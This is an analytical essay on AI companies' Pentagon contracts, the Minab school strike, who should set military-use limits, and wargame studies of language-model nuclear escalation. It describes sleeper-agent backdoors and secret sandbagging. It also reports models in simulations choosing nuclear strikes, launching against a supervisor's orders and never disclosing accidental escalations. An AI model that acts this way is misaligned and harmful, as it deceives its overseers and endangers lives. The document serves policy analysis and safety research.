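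Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried about what a hurried revision would contain, asked Hegseth in a letter how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops and whether 90 days left enough time for analysis. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, is less worried. He says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That gives us good reason to expect tests of whether a weapon hits what its operator aims at, but less reason to expect much human judgment about whom to aim at.

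Revising the directive could also make the contract stricter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the directive cover the software that selects targets and commands drones, as well as the drones themselves. The directive now excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which arguably leaves out a targeting platform such as Maven. If the Pentagon adopted the recommendation, software that could choose and attack targets on its own would need the same approvals as an autonomous missile, and OpenAI's clause would cover more.

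### "Intentionally" used for surveillance

OpenAI's original surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing law. Astral Codex Ten objected that this did not rule out the bulk analysis of purchased data that Amodei had warned about, which could, for example, be used to score each citizen's presumed loyalty.

On 2 March OpenAI announced two additional sentences in its Pentagon contract. Under these, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially bought data. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location data without warrants, with the approval of Pentagon lawyers.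 The amendment is a real improvement because it seems to forbid something that the government considers legal. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes the contract as permitting any legal surveillance, which oversimplifies the amended text.

The critics' remaining objection is to "intentionally" and "deliberate". When an agency intercepts foreign communications and picks up Americans' messages on the way, it calls this incidental collection and treats it as lawful. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even use the word "surveillance" for having a model compile files on citizens from government and commercial databases. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

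OpenAI has the better argument about purchased data, because the parties would have had little reason to mention it if files compiled from it didn't count, but the critics are more convincing about data the government collected while looking for something else.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance is not among the clauses the company quoted, and Carson doesn't believe it is in the contract, though it may be. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear this up only by releasing the contract's text.

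### The cloud, the safety stack and the engineers

OpenAI relies on a technical limit as well as the contract's wording. Its models run only in data centres, never on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on board. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in a data centre can steer a drone over a radio link, as human pilots do. That is right, and the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the software runs.

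The cloud-only restriction still rules out an important use, which is guiding a drone that has lost its link to the operator. CSIS describes that link as the critical weakness of today's drones, because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it, and onboard autonomy is meant to remove that weakness. But a cloud-only model could have chosen the drone's target before take-off.

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. If the contract provides this, it is the strongest protection in the agreement, because it does not depend on how "lawful" is interpreted. But OpenAI has not published the clause, and it is hard to see how the Pentagon could have agreed to it. If the stack's classifiers block only unlawful requests, OpenAI has to judge legality from a prompt. If they also block some lawful requests, OpenAI is doing what the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic, and NSPM-11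 now directs agencies to avoid suppliers that are able to "prevent use" of a system.

OpenAI will also have cleared engineers working with the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". That phrase usually describes a person who approves each action, but the researchers can't do that for a Pentagon with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. Astral Codex Ten consulted a lawyer who was very sceptical that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive work. The engineers and researchers will probably be more useful for finding faults than for catching misuse.

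### What Google, xAI and the others accepted

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Google's terms, agreed in April, look different. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which relies on reporting by The Information, the parties agree that the system "should not" be used for mass surveillance at home or to run autonomous weapons without "appropriate" oversight and control by people. The clause expressly includes target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses don't mention. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

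The larger difference is that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson called supplying its commercial models on industry-standard terms a responsible approach. Google still turns down some military work. Tom's Hardware reports that it left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

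xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), and no exceptions to it have become public. Fortune (2026) lists NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon as agreeing to similar terms. For NVIDIA's open-weight models, which the customer can retrain, control over safety settings would mean little anyway.

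### What the supplier owes

A model can fail badly at a task the contract permits, so the supplier's duties go well beyond limits on use. The supplier should first tell the customer what the model can't do reliably. American law already gives military suppliers a reason to do this. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine co-pilot had drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier isn't liable for such a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. A developer probably can't count on this defence for a general-purpose model, which has few precise specifications, but the duty to warn still makes sense.

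Fulfilling that duty takes more than a notice that the model may make mistakes. An officer needs to know how often the model misreads a map, whether it does worse in Persian than in English, and whether it is right more often when it sounds sure. Amodei made this kind of disclosure when he told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, whatever one thinks of his demand for a ban.

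The developer and the armed forces have to test the model together, because the developer knows the model, while the armed forces know the enemy and have the classified data. Testing also takes many trials. If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So to be 95% confident that the model errs less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. The trials also have to resemble real use. A model that has only been given up-to-date records may do very well in tests but badly in a war, when records may be out of date.

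Those results apply to one version of the model. The Department of Defense directive requires new tests when someone changes a weapon already in the field, and a new senior review if the algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones. But Hegseth's January memo calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. That is fine for a chatbot that fills in travel forms. For targeting, the customer should decide when to switch, and the developer should keep the old version running until then. Classifiers need a similar rule, because a new one could block a request that worked the day before. A sensible contract would let the developer respond to an attack on the system immediately and require notice for other changes.

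Continuity of service is harder to reconcile with the developer's rights. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, and because the model runs in the cloud, OpenAI may also be able to switch the model off. NSPM-11 is meant to take that ability away from suppliers. A developer could still keep the right to end the contract if it had to give notice first. The Pentagon needed about half a year to move most of its classified work off Claude, which gives some idea of how long the notice would have to be.

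The developer also has to keep the model secure. A thief who copies the weights can use them to find inputs that make the model fail, and a saboteur with access to the training data can plant a fault. US defence contracts commonly give suppliers 72 hours to report a cyber incident. That may be too slow for a model in a targeting system, so the developer should warn the customer as soon as it suspects tampering.

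Finally, the developer must not build in hidden behaviour, such as having the model secretly do a task badly because it disapproves of it. A refusal that the developer has disclosed is not hidden. Testing is a poor safeguard against hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a customer who had tested such a model only with "2023" in the prompt would have found nothing wrong. The developer can't guarantee that its model has no hidden behaviour, since an intruder or an accident of training might have put some there, but it can promise not to plant any, to look for it, and to report what it finds.

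### The Minab school strike

The Pentagon was still using Claude when the American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. In the first days of the war, American forces struck a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to NOTUS, they had listed the building as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

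There is no serious doubt about the strike or the deaths. Officials have described moving Maven to other models, which confirms that the Pentagon had Claude inside it. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The evidence for Claude's part in those strikes comes from press reports, and NOTUS writes only that it "reportedly" helped.

Nobody has shown publicly that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That claim is hard to assess without the logs. Even if it is true, the software could have worked as designed and accurately displayed a record that was wrong.

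Planners may have copied an old label from a database without using a language model. Claude may have ranked the building as a target because of the label, with nothing on the screen to show how old the record was. Or Claude may have had newer evidence of a school, in a report or an image caption, and left it out of its summary. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the request Maven sent to Claude, Claude's answer, the model version and the screen the planner saw. The Pentagon should have these records, and Palantir may have some of them. Anthropic could not see the prompts and does not have the records.

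In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). His ignorance is believable, given how little the company could see. His remark about the human decision is less helpful. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and even if many teams shared the work, each reviewer depended on what the software displayed. If one record in 100 was out of date, about ten of the thousand targets would be wrong. Axios reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for human control of AI weapons. Five seconds might stop an operator from approving a target by reflex, but it is too little time to discover that a barracks has become a school.

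The contested limits would not have prevented this. Anthropic's two limits allowed a model to help with targeting as long as a person made the decision, and so do the published terms of OpenAI and Google. Better testing on old records might have helped, and so might requiring the system to show the date of its evidence.

### What the customer owes in return

The customer owes it to the developer to use the model lawfully, which in war includes taking feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. A model's answer does not relieve a commander of that duty. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software". The official is right about who must answer for a strike, but if the armed forces take that responsibility, they must also find out what happened when a strike goes wrong,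 because no one else can.

They should then tell the supplier. *Helene Curtis Industries v. United States* (1963) is an old precedent for sharing what only the government knows. The Army had ordered a disinfectant powder and knew that making it would require an extra grinding step, but the company did not. The court held that the government should have told the company. That case concerned information needed to make the product, so it may not cover reports of failures in use. But the reasoning carries over, because a developer can't fix a fault it doesn't know about, and the same model may be repeating that fault in other commands and in allied armies.

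Secrecy makes this harder but rarely impossible. Anthropic would need to know that the model had treated an old label as current, which version did so, and roughly what the request looked like, but not the coordinates of the school. Pentagon staff could build an artificial example that produces the same error and share it. Where the details can't leave the classified network, the developer's cleared engineers could look at the logs there.

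Existing rules do not require any of this. The directive requires the armed forces to monitor weapons in the field and collect data on them, but not to share the data with a model's developer. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, but that would probably not cover a strike that a person approved from a list that software may have helped draw up.

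The customer also has to let suppliers ask questions. One of Emil Michael's reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk was an executive's question about an operation, and staff at other developers will have noticed. If a company can lose its contract for asking how a model performed, companies will ask less, and the Pentagon will hear about fewer faults.

### Who can check

| Duty | Who can check it | What rests on trust |
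|---|---|---|
| Disclosing weaknesses | Pentagon testers, for the tasks they try | Weaknesses the developer knows of and nobody tests for |
| Realistic testing | The Pentagon's operational test office, its inspector general, Congress | For the public, nearly everything |
| Continuity and consent to updates | The customer, from the service itself | Whether a developer that can switch the model off will refrain in a crisis |
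| Security of the model | Government inspectors at the developer's sites | That no theft has gone unnoticed |
| No hidden behaviour | Inspectors with access to training records, in part | Most of it |
| Lawful use and contract limits | Pentagon lawyers, the inspector general, Congress; the developer only where it can see requests | For most developers on classified networks, nearly everything |
| Reporting failures | The inspector general or Congress, by comparing logs with reports | For the developer, nearly everything |

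The Pentagon can't see what happened in training, the developer usually can't see what happens on a classified network, and more contract language won't change that. If OpenAI has the control it claims over its classifiers, they would give it some view of how the Pentagon uses its models. Otherwise, both sides need someone with clearances who works for neither the developer nor the officials running the operation. For example, an inspector general with the Maven logs could probably establish whether Claude ever handled the record of the Minab school, and could tell Anthropic without revealing anything else about the strike.

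## Who should decide which military uses are acceptable?

Someone has to set the limits on how the Pentagon uses an AI model before anyone can check whether it has kept to them. When Donald Trump banned Anthropic from government work, he accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Anthropic's supporters answer that the Constitution does not oblige a company to sell its product for every purpose.

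### The case for elected governments

People can die because of military decisions they never agreed to, so whoever makes those decisions should answer to the public. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not a developer's directors, who answer to its owners. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good as well as profit, but the public does not choose them either.

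The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, made this argument in an amicus brief, which is filed by someone who is not a party to the case. Thayer says it was the only such brief to support the government in the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026) writes in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company that markets itself as indispensable to the country's future cannot then decide when the country may use its technology in its own defence. AFPI also argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical product creates a risk in the field even if it means no harm. Officers who have planned around a model might discover during an attack that it refuses a task. Anthropic could not switch off the Pentagon's copy of Claude, but trained refusals could still cause this problem.

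Voters have less control over these decisions than the argument implies. Hegseth was appointed, and Trump cannot run again because he is in his second term. Voters also elect Congress, which has passed no law requiring developers to permit every lawful use. The principle that elected officials should decide therefore supports limits set by Congress at least as strongly as it supports the Pentagon's freedom to act where Congress has not legislated.

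A supplier that declines a sale also decides only what its own product will do. Its refusal prevents a military use only if nobody else can do the work. Until February, Anthropic was the only leading developer approved for classified military networks (Newsday, 2026), so that condition was closer to being met then than it is now. The Pentagon had some reason to resent depending on one company's terms, and it has since solved that problem by signing up other companies.

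### The case for supplier limits

Anthropic had far more support in court. The D.C. Circuit's docket includes briefs from 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians. But many of its supporters defended a supplier's right to refuse terms without being punished, which is narrower than a right to set limits. In the California case, 22 former military leaders, including former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, called Hegseth's action "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership". They also warned that "sudden uncertainty" about software embedded in military platforms could put soldiers at risk during operations. A government can therefore also fail its soldiers during an operation by banning a model they rely on.

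Former national security officials based their case on freedom to contract. In a passage quoted in the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026), they wrote that Anthropic may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses and that the Pentagon may buy a different product. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that backed Anthropic, accepts that the government may decline to contract with a company that won't meet its terms. Since Thayer concedes the same freedom to companies, both sides agree that either party may refuse a contract. They disagree mainly about a supplier that wants to keep selling to the government while keeping its limits on use.

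Four trade associations argued in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can turn a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding. They filed the brief on 22 April, and nine days later the Pentagon named eight suppliers for its classified networks, so the largest companies were evidently not put off. Smaller ones may be, since they can less easily afford to rebuild a product that contains a banned model.

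Civil liberties groups defended one of the limits itself. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology explain why requiring uses to be "lawful" protects Americans so little from surveillance. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain data from a communications company, but it doesn't cover purchases from data brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency's staff needed only internal approval to search the phone locations it had bought. The military also bought data from a company whose code ran inside a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of phone-location records, but the Defense Intelligence Agency thinks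 the ruling doesn't apply to purchases.

Because AI could turn purchased data into a file on everybody, a developer has a good reason to withhold its model, but that doesn't show that the developer has chosen the right limit. Anthropic set its limit without asking the public, and the ACLU and CDT note that it reportedly did not object to the use of Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages to people abroad.

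### Three kinds of limit

A supplier may set a limit because its product is not reliable enough for a use, because it thinks the use is wrong, or because it objects to a particular operation.

When a supplier limits a military use because its product is not reliable enough, it relies on facts that it is well placed to know. The government can test the supplier's claim, and the limit should end once the product is reliable enough. Such a limit hardly challenges democratic authority, because the supplier does not object to what the government is trying to do.

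A supplier's engineering knowledge does not make it a better judge than anyone else of whether a use is wrong. The supplier may still decline to take part, since it would share responsibility for the result, and it can say so before anyone relies on the product. But its moral views give it no say over how the government uses other companies' software.

A supplier's objections to a particular operation are the hardest to defend. The supplier probably hasn't seen the intelligence behind the operation, and soldiers may already be depending on its model. AFPI's argument is strongest here. Even with a duty not to obstruct, the supplier may still ask questions afterwards and stop supplying the model after giving notice.

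Anthropic sometimes mixed moral and reliability arguments for its limits on military use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence but were not yet reliable enough. But he had also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability concern. He also worried that a few people could control a drone army, a moral objection to autonomous weapons that better accuracy would not resolve. In an email of 15 January, he attributed the limits to the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". According to the record in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company also said that dropping them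 would "contradict our deeply held values". These explanations can both be true, but a Pentagon official could not have known from them whether any test result would end the ban on autonomous weapons.

The government made the opposite mistake by treating standing limits as objections to particular operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. But the two limits applied to every operation, and Anthropic had stated them in advance.

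The reason for a limit matters a great deal for who should decide, because it determines which side knows more and what would justify lifting the limit. The D.C. Circuit treated the reason as irrelevant, and an officer whose software has just refused a task would probably agree with the court.

### A lawful but unreliable use

Suppose 100 drones attack a military base, and each one that gets through kills 0.1 people on average. (All figures here are invented.) If operators approve each shot, they will stop 70 drones. If a model selects the targets and fires by itself, it will stop 90, but there is a one in 20 chance that it will also shoot down a friendly aircraft with ten people on board. On average, using the model prevents two deaths from drones and causes half a death from shooting down the aircraft, so the commander should probably use it. If only ten drones attack, and the percentages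 stopped and the risk to the aircraft stay the same, the model prevents 0.2 deaths and still causes half a death, so the commander should leave it off.

The law of war forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target, so a sufficiently unreliable model would be unlawful, though this one probably would not be. Whether to use it depends on the size of the attack, which the developer can't know when it writes a contract. A fixed ban would be the wrong policy in the large attack, and there would be no time to ask the company for an exception.

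This case favours the government only if the commander knows about the one in 20 chance, which the developer may be the first to discover. Aircraft makers deal with a similar problem by publishing load limits. A pilot who exceeds the limit to get people away from a fire does not wrong the manufacturer, but should have to explain the decision afterwards. A developer could likewise state what its model can't do reliably and leave decisions in emergencies to the commander. A developer that is unwilling to have its model used this way at all should refuse to supply it for weapons before the base depends on it.

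### A use that a secret opinion makes lawful

Suppose a government lawyer writes a classified opinion that a model may use purchased data to compile a file on every American, because software reading a file is not "surveillance". The Pentagon would then treat this use as lawful, and a contract that allows "all lawful uses" would permit it. Because the opinion is classified, voters wouldn't know about it and couldn't vote out the officials responsible.

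Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the National Security Agency (NSA) wiretapped without warrants in a programme called StellarWind and the CIA tortured prisoners. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel secretly approved both. The public saw their memos only years later, and independent lawyers widely rejected them. The government also secretly decided that nearly every domestic phone record was "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations and collected these records for almost a decade.

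USA Today reported in 2006 that one supplier, the telephone company Qwest, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records because the agency would not seek a court's approval. Qwest could be right to ask for a court order without being a better judge of national security than the NSA, but its refusal protected only its own customers.

This case therefore favours a supplier's limit, although the limit might not work. On a classified network the developer would not see the files being compiled, and the lawyers who reinterpreted the statute could also reinterpret the contract. The ban would still give an uneasy Pentagon official a second rule to cite. The secret opinion might be correct, and a refusal would then delay the government until it persuaded Congress or found another supplier. That delay would be much easier to bear than one during a drone attack.

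### Laws, published terms and outside review

Many people on both sides would prefer that Congress decide. More than two dozen former defence and intelligence officials, academics and technology policy leaders asked it for clear policies on AI in domestic surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*. Rosen argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that contracts cannot replace such rules. A statute would bind every agency, whichever model it used, and elected representatives would write it. But a statute already required court orders for domestic wiretaps when the StellarWind surveillance program began without them. A new one would have to describe the forbidden result concretely, such as a file on someone no court has allowed the agency to investigate, and require the government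 to show Congress any legal opinion interpreting the ban. It would help less with unreliable weapons, since Congress can require tests but can't sensibly set error rates for every use.

Publishing the contract terms is a more modest reform. Rosen notes that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards in private and without congressional oversight. She adds that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibits the mass surveillance of foreigners. Allied governments could challenge that gap more easily if they could read the terms. The Pentagon could publish usage limits but keep test results secret, since an enemy could exploit a list of a model's weaknesses. However, publishing the terms would not reveal a secret reinterpretation of them.

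Finding that out requires someone who can see how the Pentagon uses the model. The court record in Anthropic's case shows that the version of Claude for national security work recorded a risk score for each prompt, but that Anthropic could not see the scores. An inspector general could have read them, but inspectors general are not fully independent. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations, and Trump dismissed the one in office, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, in January 2025.

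Legislators are harder to dismiss, but they need expert help. After a briefing on StellarWind in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and secrecy rules barred him from consulting his staff. Committees that review military AI would need their own engineers and lawyers with security clearances. Courts can also examine secret evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* supported Anthropic but sought to preserve the Pentagon's lawful powers, and suggested that the Pentagon submit its evidence under seal if necessary.

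Another compromise would let a supplier refuse uses only before it signs. That would protect soldiers from sudden objections and still allow limits based on reliability or conscience. Anthropic would have complied with this rule, because its two limits were in its terms from the start and the Pentagon wanted to change them. But Congress would have to protect such refusals, since the Pentagon can now count them towards a finding of risk. The rule would also keep a supplier in a contract if the government later reinterpreted a term in a secret opinion. An inspector general could tell the supplier that the reading had changed, without disclosing the opinion, and the supplier could then give notice and end the contract.

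## Do AI models escalate in simulated crises?

A commander could ask a model for advice in a crisis under any of the limits that the Pentagon and its suppliers have argued over. No government has published records of a model advising it in a real crisis, so the evidence about what models might recommend comes from simulations.

### How a simulation works

A researcher gives a language model a role, such as president of an invented country, and describes a crisis. The model picks an action from a list that might range from opening talks to launching nuclear missiles. A second model often plays the rival country. In longer simulations, a program works out the consequences, adds them to the description and prompts the model for another decision. Each round is called a turn. The simplest studies have only one turn, so they work like questionnaires.

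Researchers score escalation by ranking the actions by severity. Many borrow from the American strategist Herman Kahn, who in 1965 described a ladder of 44 rungs leading up to all-out nuclear war. A study may report the highest rung a model reached, its average rung, or how often it chose anything nuclear. A model that constantly threatens nuclear war but never starts one looks alarming by its highest rung but harmless if the researcher counts only launches. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) also scores legal and moral risk.

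### The early studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), all five models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, escalated in simulated games, even from a peaceful start. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, while another model described the results of their actions. The games began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the nations could choose from 27 actions, including trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers measured escalation by subtracting 2 points for a de-escalating action and adding 4 for posturing, 28 for a violent attack and 60 for a nuclear one. Some models began arms races, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict.

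A later experiment by Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. However, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes that required no retraining substantially reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study. This is encouraging, but the changes help only if the people using a model in a crisis remember to make them.

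Human players escalate too. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame in which the defence secretary took part, a war in Europe ended in a general nuclear exchange. A nuclear strike in a game therefore doesn't show that a model is more dangerous than the people it would advise. Testing that requires models and people to play the same game.

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), more than a hundred national security experts played a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, and language models then played the same game. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked for a team's decision directly or had the model write out the team's discussion first. Telling a model about the players' backgrounds and preferences made little difference, although these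 affect how real teams play. The models are now long out of date, but most newer studies have no human players. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares how eight models behaved in a simulated crisis over Greenland with records of how states behaved in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In the most detailed recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns. The players led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

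The menu had 30 actions. Payne gave each one a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, and hid these values from the models. The lowest-valued action that involved an actual nuclear strike, on a single military target, was set at 450. Whenever a model chose an action valued at 125 or more, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would move the action one to three steps up the scale. Only the side that had the accident would know it was accidental.

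| Model | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by accident |

Each percentage is a share of a model's 14 appearances, counting a game the model played against itself as two. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. That figure may be slightly too high, because it counts every choice of 450 or more, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats against cities rather than attacks. Even so, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945.

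No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of moves. Threats seldom made a rival back down. After a choice of 450 or more, the opponent de-escalated on its next turn in only four of 28 cases.

The rules explain much of this. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the higher rung, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. So a player automatically lost territory if it made a concession and its rival did not. When Claude played itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5 but won on turn 7 by threatening its rival's cities while the rival made a lesser nuclear threat. A real leader who tried that might provoke a nuclear war instead of gaining territory. The models' refusal to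 concede may therefore show mainly that they understood the game.

The rules explain the models' handling of accidents less easily. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts suggested that the models consider telling the other side, which would not have lost them any territory, but no model said that an escalation had been unintended. Rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. In a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a lost American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, advice that left out the option of explaining the mistake could be very dangerous.

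### How one game reached nuclear war

These pressures combined in one of the games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The prompt told each side that its rival wanted to overthrow its government, that defeat could mean the execution of its leaders, and that "all options must be considered". After 20 turns, the side with more territory would win.

On turn 13, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure and the threat to its survival might bias it towards worst-case interpretations. On turn 17, it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it made a direct nuclear threat but chose only a large conventional offensive.

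By turn 19, Gemini had a record of GPT-5.2 threatening more than it carried out. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would be deterred by Gemini's nuclear superiority and would mobilise its conventional forces. But GPT-5.2 was behind on territory, had almost no time left, and predicted that Gemini would expand its own nuclear attacks. It chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it called "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then turned them into an attack on Gemini's capital and population centres, and the game ended.

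Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, though he allows that this may not have been intentional. The model's private reasoning supports the simpler explanation that it was losing, running out of time and expecting an attack. In another of their games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 might stop bluffing, but it forecast restraint there too.

Deadlines seem to have strongly affected GPT-5.2's play. It reached 450 in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Claude won every game without a deadline but only two of six with one.

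But the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. The instructions for one included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so the deadline was probably not the only cause of what followed. The best evidence that deadlines matter by themselves comes from a scenario about rare-earth mining permits, whose text does not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and carried out a limited nuclear strike to win the mining concession.

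### Asking for advice instead of handing over command

Governments are more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it run a war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI, is closer to that advisory use. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them crises, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a real country. They asked each model every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

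In each crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM, compared with 40% if the options were picked at random. Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of cases, and Claude never did.

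GPT-5.2 almost never recommended a nuclear strike in this benchmark, but it almost always did in a third experiment. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and that a launch would win immediately. It did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs, even when its side was already winning. How often a model recommends a nuclear strike therefore means little without the prompt and rules used in the test.

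The choice of answer options can also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. The original options were only cooperation or refusal, so some of the recorded refusals probably came from models that would have cooperated with conditions. The crisis results are more reliable because, outside arms control, most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled the original options.

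The variation between runs is harder to attribute to the menu. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five planning teams each ask it once, the chance that at least one team gets that recommendation is about two in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). A team that gets it may not know that other teams got different advice.

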